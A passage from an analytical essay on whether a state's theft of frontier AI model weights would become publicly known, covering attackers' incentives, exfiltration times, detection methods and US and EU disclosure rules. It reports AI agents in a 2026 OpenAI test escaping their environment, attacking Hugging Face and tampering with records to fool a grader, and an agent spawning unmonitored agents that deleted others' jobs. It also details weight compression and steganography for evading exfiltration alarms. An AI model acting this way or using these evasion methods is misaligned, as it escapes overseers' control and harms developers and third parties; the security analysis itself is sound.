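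If the reduction lasts, the record of no publicly known thefts becomes a poor guide to the future, because it mostly covers years when a Chinese developer could get billions of tokens from the best American models with little more than false names and credit cards.

### Staying inside

A state that gets into a developer's network could read the company's messages and research plans, and learn which models are coming and what they can do, without taking any weights. Access also stays useful longer than a copy of any single model, because the company will soon train a better one.

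An intruder who copies the weights risks losing access to the developer's systems. The files are massive, and at least one developer, Anthropic, limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to weights. Reading documents attracts less attention. Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance to steal a model, since developers would tighten their security afterwards, but adds that it wouldn't be surprising if they got many, because security is hard.

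States sometimes gain access to a system and wait to use it. CNAS notes that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, placed itself inside American critical infrastructure in advance of any attack. The Russian hackers who used Claude also worked to stay inside their victims' systems. Their AI agents checked whether security products had recognised their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The hackers also registered their own devices in victims' accounts to keep a way in. Yet the same group extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data, including a drone maker's complete software kit for a vision system. Spies who value lasting access may still steal a lot when they expect to get away with it.

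An intruder can therefore breach a developer without stealing its weights. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of its AI designs, according to The Cipher Brief. A state with similar access to a developer today might be reading its staff's messages while it waits for a model worth the risk of copying. There would be no publicly known theft of weights, even though the developer's defenses had already failed in an important respect.

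### What disclosure would cost the thief

If a state did copy the weights, it would probably lose any access it still had once the theft became known. The developer would search its systems, replace passwords and keys, and repair the flaws that had let the intruder in. If the flaw was in widely used software, repairing it could also close the state's way into many other targets. Other developers would look for the same intruder. The victim might also release its best model early, which would make the copy less valuable. Banerjee expects the victim to do this if a thief began selling the stolen model.

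The victim's government could retaliate by charging the hackers, expelling diplomats or carrying out cyber operations of its own. It could also punish the companies that benefited. Writers at Just Security have proposed escalating penalties for Chinese companies that distil American models. These would start with the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company, and go on to financial sanctions. A company caught with stolen weights could expect penalties at least as severe. For a Chinese developer that depends on foreign chips and customers, the penalties might outweigh the benefit of the model.

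Some of these costs don't depend on the public finding out. Once the victim has discovered and removed the intruder, the state has lost its access whether or not it keeps quiet, but it still risks sanctions and embarrassment. The state therefore has the most reason for secrecy while the victim suspects nothing, which is also when nobody else is well placed to reveal the theft.

### A model of when to use a cyber capability

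The political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev studied the trade-off between using a capability and preserving it in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). Their subject was a government with a secret means of attack, such as knowledge of a software flaw that nobody has repaired. If it uses the flaw, the victim may notice and fix it. If it waits, someone may fix the flaw anyway. They describe the capability by two probabilities:

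- Stealth, S, is the chance that the capability will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner leaves it alone.

Let g be the gain from using the capability now, which Axelrod and Iliev call the stakes and which varies from one period to the next. Let V be the expected value of having a working capability at the start of a period, and w the weight the owner gives to the next period compared with this one. Using the capability now is worth g + wSV, the immediate gain plus the chance of being able to use it again. Waiting is worth wPV. The owner should therefore act when

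g ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is a threshold. If using the capability is hardly more likely to expose it than not using it, S is close to P, the threshold is close to zero, and even a small gain justifies using it. If use would probably expose the capability, the owner should save it for an important occasion.

Suppose the gain is 10 in one month out of ten, chosen at random, and 1 in the others, and that the owner cares equally about all months (w = 1). The table uses these invented numbers to compare the expected total gain from using the capability every month with that from saving it for the high-gain months.

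| Stealth (S) | Persistence (P) | Gain from using it every month | Gain from waiting for a big month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

A capability is worth saving only if using it would be conspicuous and it is likely to last if unused. Otherwise, including whenever the capability is stealthy, it makes sense to use it at once. Axelrod and Iliev applied this reasoning to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Using it quickly made sense because it was hard to detect, it relied on flaws that someone might have repaired at any time, and the stakes were high.

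For a spy inside an AI developer, reading documents resembles the top row, while copying the weights is more like the middle row. The spy should therefore read now and save the copying for an unusually valuable model. But a developer that is visibly improving its security lowers the persistence of the spy's access. Anthropic has said, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that it plans ambitious research projects to protect itself against the best-resourced attackers. A spy who expected these projects to succeed would be closer to the bottom row and would have reason to copy the weights before the new defenses were in place.

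Axelrod and Iliev's model needs some adjustment once the state has its copy of the weights, because the developer can't repair or recall that copy. The state can still lose the access that might deliver the next model. Running the copy on an isolated network poses little risk to that access, so the state should do so immediately. Announcing the theft, or letting a company sell the stolen model, would put the access in much greater danger and would make sense only for an unusually large gain. Axelrod and Iliev also assume that the range of possible stakes stays the same over time. With frontier models, the stakes tend to rise while each copy becomes outdated, which gives the state even more reason to protect its access.

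All this describes what a patient and rational government would do. But intelligence services also have to defend their budgets and impress their superiors, so an officer may prefer to steal a model this year rather than wait, when a successor might be the one to get a better model.

### Reasons to reveal a theft

A government might want the theft to become known to hurt the victim. Publishing the weights would destroy much of their commercial value and embarrass a developer that had promised to keep them safe. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do this because of the diplomatic consequences. But a state can publish through a front. According to a US indictment, Russian military intelligence published stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016 under the guise of Guccifer 2.0, a lone hacker it had invented. A country would be most tempted if it had no good use for the model and wanted to damage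 American companies. China has less reason to publish, since that would give the model to all its rivals.

Deterrence gives a state only a weak reason to disclose a theft publicly. The state might want Washington to know that it has a model capable of serious cyberattacks, but it could tell American officials privately, or demonstrate what the model can do without explaining where it came from. Neither would necessarily make the theft public.

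A government that shares a stolen model with a favored company is more likely to be found out than one that keeps it for itself. The company's managers would be tempted to offer customers the model, or something trained on it, and developers have ways of recognizing their own models, such as training them to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. Anthropic has suggested, in a statement about open-weight models, that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the intelligence service. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model.

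A state that stole a model may be most likely to give itself away through carelessness. The Russian hackers who used Claude ran much of their operation on an American company's servers, where the company's investigators could study it, and one of them used a recognisable alias. A stolen model would also need engineers to run it and officials to decide who could use it, any of whom could talk or make a mistake. Still, none of these people would be trying to publicise the theft, and a small group working on an isolated network might avoid attention for years.

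### How likely an attempt is

Public statements don't settle whether a state has tried to steal frontier model weights. Vice President Vance said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" for military and intelligence purposes, but he named no model or victim in the passage Anthropic quotes. Any estimate of whether states have tried therefore has to rest mainly on their incentives.

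Those incentives have grown stronger. Models that can find and exploit software flaws are more useful to an intelligence service than the chatbots of 2023, and developers now keep some of their strongest models to themselves. An attempt also looks feasible. Faisal reports that two people familiar with security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals. A capable state could reasonably expect to succeed without using its best methods. The reasons not to try include the cheaper substitutes, China's shortage of chips, the risk of sanctions, and the advantages of reading a developer's secrets without taking its weights.

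Several states are capable of a determined operation, and only one needs to try. If three of them each had a 10% chance of mounting one against at least one frontier developer between early 2023 and December 2026, and decided independently, the chance that at least one state did so would be 27%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 88%. Any value of a from about 0.3 to 0.9 is therefore defensible. The inputs are judgments, and states that see the same opportunity don't decide independently, but public evidence about these secret decisions is too limited to justify a figure close to 0 or 1. The figure would be lower for a single developer, especially one whose models lag behind the best.

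If an operation succeeds 80% of the time against weak defenses, as assumed earlier, this range gives a maximum likelihood ratio between about 1.3 and 3.6. Even if every theft became public, the absence of known thefts could raise someone's confidence that developers can resist states from 50% to at most 57% at the low end of the range and 78% at the high end.

If a state has tried to steal model weights, it may well have done so in the past year, when the models became more valuable and distillation began to get harder. An operation that began after Anthropic announced its new defenses against distillation in October would be less than two months old, and the intruders might still be looking for the weights.

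## Whether the victim would notice

If a state copied a model's weights and kept quiet about it, the developer's own security staff would be best placed to find out. In the formula for visibility, d is the chance that they know by now, whether they discovered the theft themselves or learned of it from others. If a government agency privately warns a developer about a breach, that raises d, even if nobody else ever hears of it.

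Detection that stops a theft doesn't count towards d. If staff spot the files leaving and cut the connection in time, the theft fails, which lowers s, the chance that an operation succeeds. Only completed thefts matter for d, and a thief who completed one got past the alarms running at the time. A developer with excellent alarms could stop nearly every thief and still take years to find out about the one it missed.

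### Entry, access and transfer

A thief working over the network has to get into the developer's systems, reach the weight files and move them out. Each step can leave traces.

A victim might notice a break-in from a login from an unfamiliar place, malware on a laptop or an account that nobody remembers creating. Skilled spies try to avoid leaving any of these signs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly summary of break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated, describes intruders who stay inside a network for more than a year, often by using genuine login details instead of malware. They also stay on equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover, such as devices at the edge of a company's network.

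An alarm on reading the weight files could also miss a theft, even though few employees have a reason to copy them. Every server that answers customers has to load a copy of the weights first, so the developer's own machines read them all the time. An intruder who already controls one of those servers needn't open any file that the server doesn't normally open, and the access log would show a familiar machine's usual activity.

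The transfer is harder to disguise, because the weights of a large model are among the largest sets of data anyone could steal from a software company, and the thief has to move them somewhere they don't normally go.

### How long the files take to leave

If a model's weights fill 10 terabytes (10 trillion bytes), a thief has to move 80 trillion bits, at eight bits per byte. This takes 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days, at 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second, and about three months at 10 megabits per second. The right-hand column of the table shows the times if the thief can first compress the files to a sixteenth of their size.

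| Speed | 10 terabytes | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

At the speeds in the top rows, a theft could be over before anyone had read the first alert. This is why Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the sensitive parts of its network. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report puts these limits first in a list of ten controls that protect its weights, and explains that they make it slower and easier to detect when someone moves several terabytes out. (The speeds in the table are examples, not Anthropic's settings.)

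Most of the other nine controls are meant to block intruders. For instance, employees' devices run only approved software, and staff with special privileges have to log in again every hour. Two of the nine also help Anthropic notice an intrusion. It collects logs from across its systems in one place, where software looks for unusual patterns. It also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, so at least one other person sees the request and might find it odd. A blocked attempt can raise an alarm too, if someone is looking. According to ai.rud.is, the August edition of the report lists the same ten controls but blacks out caveats on six of them, without identifying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the gaps are, and Anthropic doesn't expect the program to stop the most skilled state attackers.

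A slow transfer helps the defender only if each extra day brings a real chance of discovery. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) use a simple model with a fixed chance of detection per day, p. A transfer that takes T days then goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. With an illustrative p of 2%, a nine-day transfer goes unnoticed 83% of the time and a 93-day transfer only 15%.

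Brown and colleagues' main finding is that a thief could compress a model's weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut a transfer from months to days. They report that this is possible because a thief, unlike a developer, doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly and can spend time and computing power restoring it after the theft. At 16 times, the three-month transfer takes less than six days. With the same 2% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of escaping notice rises from 15% to 89%.

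The tests of how well restored models worked covered only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights), far fewer than in a frontier model. Larger models' weights also seemed easier to compress, but that finding comes from comparing the compressed numbers with the originals, which is a weaker test than running the model. The 100-fold figure is therefore uncertain for the models a state would want, though even 16-fold compression would badly weaken an alarm that relies on data volume.

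Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection is also too simple. A volume alarm might catch a careless thief on the first day but never catch one who stays below its threshold, however long the transfer takes. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would send out 108 gigabytes a day. A developer that serves customers may already send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, so the increase would be visible but perhaps not shocking. If the thief spread the compressed weights over the same three months, the extra traffic would be less than 7 gigabytes a day.

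### Checking the answers for hidden data

A thief could use steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking data, to hide the weights in the answers that a server sends to customers. The theft would not show up as extra traffic, so a defender who measures only volume would not notice it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for exfiltration, which means moving stolen data out of the victim's systems. The check relies on how a language model generates text: at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using a random number. Suppose the model gives "the" a 60% chance, "a" 30% and "this" 10%. A random number between 0 and 0.6 selects "the", one between 0.6 and 0.9 selects "a", and anything higher selects "this". Computers generate such numbers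 from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can work out which token an honest server should have picked.

To hide data in an answer, an intruder has to choose some tokens to encode that data instead of letting the random numbers determine them. The server might then write "the" when a random number of 0.72 should have produced a different token. In the proposed system, a separate, trusted machine looks for such deviations by running the same model on the answer with the same seed. This takes less computing time than writing the answer did, because the checker can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

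Even honest servers sometimes produce different tokens in two runs with the same seed, because tiny rounding differences between chips and programs slightly shift the probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each token was under honest conditions and flagged those that ordinary rounding was unlikely to explain. A thief could still smuggle out the small amount of data that fits within the normal variation.

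They tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. For the largest, it cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%, which would slow a thief by a factor of at least 200. If a server sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the developer may well have released a better model. The abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%. Over a million checks, that is the difference between up to 10,000 false alarms to investigate and 100.

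A thief who knows about the check can either move data quickly and probably get caught, or stay below the amount it can detect and take longer. Compressing the weights first would recover some of the lost time. The check also covers only one route for getting the weights out, and it fails if the intruder controls the machine that runs it. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, so at least one frontier developer has taken an interest, but tests on open-weight models don't show whether any company was running such a system during the years without a publicly known theft.

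### Copies that never cross the network

None of these defenses would detect a copy that leaves some other way. Anthropic lists six kinds of attack on its weights, including physical attacks, tampering with suppliers and breaking into its cloud systems. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their calculations, because someone who can carry the data out doesn't need the network. An employee with permission to use the weights also doesn't have to break in, so there may be no intruder to detect.

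Theft is also harder to notice when copies are kept outside the developer's own buildings. Anthropic sells access to its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and a version for the US government runs on Amazon's classified clouds. If a theft began inside one of these clouds, some of the evidence might be in records that the cloud company keeps and the developer rarely sees.

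### What break-ins at other companies show

No one has a set of stolen frontier models from which to calculate d, but Mandiant's figures show how long ordinary companies take to notice intruders. Among the break-ins it investigated in 2025, the median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Extortion gangs lower this median because they announce themselves. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that spies used to keep secret access to victims' systems.

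(An average isn't directly comparable with a median, since a few very long cases can pull it up.)

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. An outside party, such as a security firm or a government agency, told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%. A spy wouldn't tell the victim, and excluding those cases, outsiders told the victim about 40% of the time. A state's victims would probably depend on outsiders more than most.

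Outsiders may not be able to warn an AI developer of a theft if it is the only target. They often learn of an espionage campaign because the same tools turn up at many companies, and each victim that finds them can warn the rest. If a state built special tools for one valuable theft, outsiders would have less to recognise. But intelligence agencies watch each other's hackers closely, and one of them might learn of a stolen model by watching the hackers who took it.

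All of Mandiant's figures describe break-ins that somebody discovered. If victims eventually discovered 50 out of 100 espionage operations, the median dwell time could be 122 days, and it could be the same if they discovered only 10. The median therefore doesn't show how many intrusions are never found. It is a fair guide to how long discovery takes when it happens, though probably an optimistic one, because intruders who are still hidden aren't in the figures yet.

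Evidence of a theft may also be gone by the time the victim looks for it. Mandiant notes that companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so a victim that discovers a BRICKSTORM intruder after a year may be unable to tell how it got in. Some intruders also delete logs. A developer could therefore learn that a spy had been in its network but never find out whether the spy took the weights. Mandiant says companies in that position may have to assume the worst, though a company might be tempted to assume that nothing was taken.

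### A stolen key at Microsoft

Microsoft's experience in 2023 shows that a very well-resourced company can fail to notice the loss of one of its most valuable secrets. A Chinese hacking group had obtained a signing key, a short secret that Microsoft used to confirm the identity of people logging in to its services. The key let the group forge that confirmation and read other people's email. The group's victims included officials at the US State and Commerce departments.

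The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when the department's security team saw unusual activity in its mailbox records and alerted the company. By then the hackers had been reading email for about a month. The mailbox records came with a more expensive Microsoft subscription, so a customer on a cheaper plan might have seen nothing.

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, criticised Microsoft for relying on a customer to discover the theft, and found that the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had said in September 2023 that the key had probably ended up in a file saved after a system crash. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had never found a crash file containing the key.

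A signing key is tiny, so its theft would never trigger an alarm based on data volume. Model weights are much larger and would be much harder to take unnoticed. But Microsoft learned of the key's theft only because the hackers used it on a customer who was watching for intrusions. If a state ran a stolen model on its own isolated machines, nobody else would have a similar chance to discover the theft.

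### The intrusion at OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws when they broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents also intruded into OpenAI's own systems, and for some time the company didn't understand what it was seeing. No state was involved and the agents weren't trying to steal weights, so the incident is relevant here only as evidence of how quickly a frontier developer notices unauthorised activity.

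OpenAI's own technical report makes it possible to put what the agents did beside what the company noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service | Around this time, an internal team saw agents swapping messages and going online without permission |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
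| 4–5 July | Made the service fail by overusing it | Staff found the break-in, shut the service down and rebuilt it |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | A new alert led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face found its side of the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI established its own role on 20 July and published it the next day.

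The monitoring worked better than the response. On 27 June a tool raised an alert within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access. The responders correctly traced it to the test but decided there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages even after the service failed in July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company acknowledging that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

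The nearly eight weeks between 26 May and 20 July do not show how long OpenAI would need to catch a spy. The staff knew that the test involved hacking, so they had an innocent explanation for alerts that might otherwise have looked alarming. They might have reacted faster to an unknown person scanning the network.

The agents were also much easier to notice than a careful spy would be. Forlini reports that outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, but they did so to fool the program that graded the test. OpenAI acted in early July only because of a crash, and a spy copying files would try hard not to cause one. According to Sabin, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including login details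 for sensors that feed the company's security monitoring. A human intruder with the same access might have been able to interfere with that monitoring.

In OpenAI's favour, once its staff realised what had happened, they could reconstruct it in detail, back to a file an agent wrote on 20 April. Good records raise the chance of discovering an old theft if somebody has a reason to look. The company has since expanded its monitoring and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But that system works partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and a human spy would leave no such record.

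### How Anthropic found out

The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026, rather than from an alarm of its own, that contractors had used Mythos Preview without permission. By then, access had been open for several weeks. Anthropic then contained the problem in only 90 minutes. The contractors had used the model through a data-labelling vendor's systems and took no weights.

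This may be the same episode that Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described on 21 April. Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor. If these are the same people, the company may have heard about them from a journalist or the journalist's source.

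Anthropic was slow to notice other incidents too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first reported on 30 July, in which Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during security tests because an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly. The office of Rep. Casar, a critic in Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest case dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. These dates come from Anthropic itself, and they suggest that the company looked because a competitor had found something.

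In a smaller episode at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an agent a broad task on a group of computers with what ai.rud.is calls very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which also ran without monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. People found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing. If the agent had copied something instead, there would have been no missing jobs for anyone to notice.

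We know the details of the OpenAI incident and the contractors' access because the companies published them, although Hugging Face and perhaps Bloomberg's source had already made part of each story public. The known incidents show that a frontier developer can take weeks or months to notice unauthorised activity, but they exclude any incident that a company never noticed, or noticed and kept to itself.

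### A range for d

Any figure for d combines a guess at the share of completed thefts that victims would ever notice with an estimate of how long noticing takes. The size of the weights, limits on outgoing data, developers' growing attention to security, and warnings from governments and other companies all make a theft easier to notice. But a completed theft has already escaped the alarms, compression makes the transfer smaller, some copies never cross the network, and a state that uses its copy quietly gives the victim no further clue. A reasonable guess is that victims would eventually notice between 40% and 70% of thefts by a capable state. The share is unlikely to be near 100%, given Microsoft's experience, or near zero, given how often companies discover spies.

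The chance that the victim has already noticed is lower for recent thefts. If half of all discoveries take more than 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases, then a victim whose intruders got in four months ago is only half as likely to have noticed by now as it is to notice eventually. The chance is then 20% to 35% for a theft that recent, and approaches 40% to 70% for one several years old, so d ranges from about 0.2 to 0.7.

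Developers with weak defenses, whose logs are probably poorer too, belong in the lower half of that range, between about 0.2 and 0.45.

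## Whether the victim must tell, and whom

A developer that discovers a theft of its weights might tell the public, only the government, or nobody. Its choice affects p, the chance that a theft it has noticed becomes public. Apart from leaks, p depends on what the law requires the developer to disclose and what it discloses voluntarily.

As of early December 2026, no AI or cybersecurity law in force in the United States requires an unlisted developer to announce a theft of weights that has hurt nobody. Most reports that such laws do require go to officials, and the public can't request copies. The table covers the main rules that could apply.

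| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery | State emergency office | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | State financial regulator | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2028 |
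| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident; the code's deadlines mention stolen weights | 5 days for a serious security breach | The EU's AI Office | Normally nothing |
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | An incident that a listed company judges important to investors | 4 business days after that judgment, unless the government grants a delay | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The filing |
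| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA), final rule pending | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA | Normally nothing |

### California and New York

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has applied since January 2026. It requires companies that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the exfiltration of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and a committee analysis by the California State Assembly gives the same wording. A company would therefore not have to report that a state had copied all its models, as long as nobody was hurt.

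The law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", so on a plain reading a theft would not trigger it until somebody had been hurt. The developer would also have to connect the injury with the stolen copy. If a foreign army used the model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, the developer might never find out that its model was involved.

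When a developer files a report, Californians can't obtain it through a public-records request. The state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would endanger national security or a developer's security.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. A company might break this rule by flatly denying a theft it knew about, but it would not break it by saying nothing. An explicit denial is therefore somewhat better evidence than silence that no theft occurred, although the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly matter to a company trying to protect its reputation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as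 a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The law protects some of those whistleblowers. Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. For this purpose, the definition of an incident is broader and includes theft of weights that causes property damage or loss. The broader definition affects only which employees are protected and does not add to what the company must report. This part of the law also does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

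New York's law will be nearly the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's condition about death or injury, but shortens the deadline to 72 hours and requires the report to go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

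New York's original bill didn't include this condition. An earlier text from the New York State Senate listed "theft" of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A state's theft of a model with strong hacking abilities would arguably have met that test as soon as the developer discovered it. The governor negotiated amendments after the legislature passed the bill, and the final version follows California's wording.

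### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under that definition alone, a theft of model weights that led to none of these harms might not count.

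However, the safety and security chapter of the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and mentions the exfiltration of model weights as an example. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A developer's lawyers could still argue that a deadline in a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition. That would be risky, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

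It is less clear whether the Act's duties cover a model that a developer uses only internally, since they mostly concern models on the European market. Yet these unreleased models may be the ones a state most wants to steal.

The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a report to the AI Office would not normally become public. But more people would know about the theft.

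### Listed companies

Only the securities rule leads directly to a public announcement. Since December 2023, most companies with shares listed in the United States have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would want to know about it. They file the disclosure on Form 8-K, which anyone can read on the SEC's website.

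Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the start of 2026. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reported in September that Anthropic was planning to offer shares to the public in the autumn. The rule covers a company once its share offering takes effect. Even before then, a company could be sued for hiding a known theft from buyers of its shares, so preparing an offering gives it a reason to consider disclosure early.

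A large company could decide that a theft wasn't material. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and its managers might conclude that one stolen model, soon to be replaced by a better one, would matter little to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI would find that much harder to argue, since their models are their main product. The four days also start when the company decides the theft is material, not when it discovers the theft. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding, but a company can reasonably spend some time finding out what an intruder took.

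The government can postpone the announcement. Under the rule, as quoted in the Department of Justice's guidelines (2023), the attorney general can grant a delay of up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a further 60, for up to 120 days in total. After that, the SEC can allow more time by special order.

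Under the guidelines, the danger has to come from the disclosure itself. A theft can badly damage national security without its disclosure doing any further harm, and the department expects that companies can usually describe an incident in terms general enough to be safe. But several of the situations in which it would consider a delay could plausibly arise when a state steals weights. The intruders may have used a software flaw that nobody can fix yet. The government may be preparing an operation against the hackers. Or disclosure might expose a confidential source, a risk the department considers higher if the company learned of the incident only because a government agency had warned it. Outsiders often discover espionage before the victim does, so this last situation could be common.

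SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2023), who voted against the rule, wrote that getting a delay approved within four days would be "quite a feat". The Justice Department advises companies to contact the FBI well before they have finished investigating. A separate securities rule allows companies to leave out information that the government has classified to protect national defense or foreign policy, and that exemption has no 120-day limit. If an intelligence agency had classified the facts of a theft, investors might learn little from a filing.

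A filing can also be vague. The company has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effects, but it needn't give technical details that would hinder its response. It might say that a "sophisticated actor" had obtained "proprietary information" from its research systems. Reporters would ask whether that meant weights, but the company might not answer.

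The SEC may repeal the rule. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, five banking and finance groups have asked it to do so, and the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of disclosure requirements in 2026. Peirce is now in the commission's majority. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, the groups argue that the rule forces companies into rapid and often premature disclosure. They prefer confidential reports to regulators. Repeal would remove the main federal rule that would make a detected theft public.

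### Federal rules on the way

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until CISA issues a final rule. The White House received the rule for review on 1 October and was still reviewing it on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Such a review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although companies may do so voluntarily.

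The law would probably cover a frontier developer if CISA kept its 2024 proposal. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposal applies to any organisation in 16 sectors, including information technology, that is too large to count as a small business, as well as to some smaller ones. A "substantial loss of confidentiality" is enough to trigger a report, even if nobody was hurt. But many companies have urged CISA to drop the size test, and without it a developer's duty to report would depend on more specific criteria for its sector.

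Even then, the public would hear nothing directly. Fein and colleagues note that the law exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and prevents regulators from taking enforcement action based on their contents. These protections encourage companies to be frank with CISA, which could use a report to warn other developers. A developer that found an intruder after such a warning might disclose the intrusion itself, so a confidential report can still make later thefts more visible.

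Forthcoming rules would also give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving sensitive but unclassified government information (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). Several AI developers sell to the government, but a commercial model's weights are the company's own information, so a theft of the weights alone would probably not trigger the duty.

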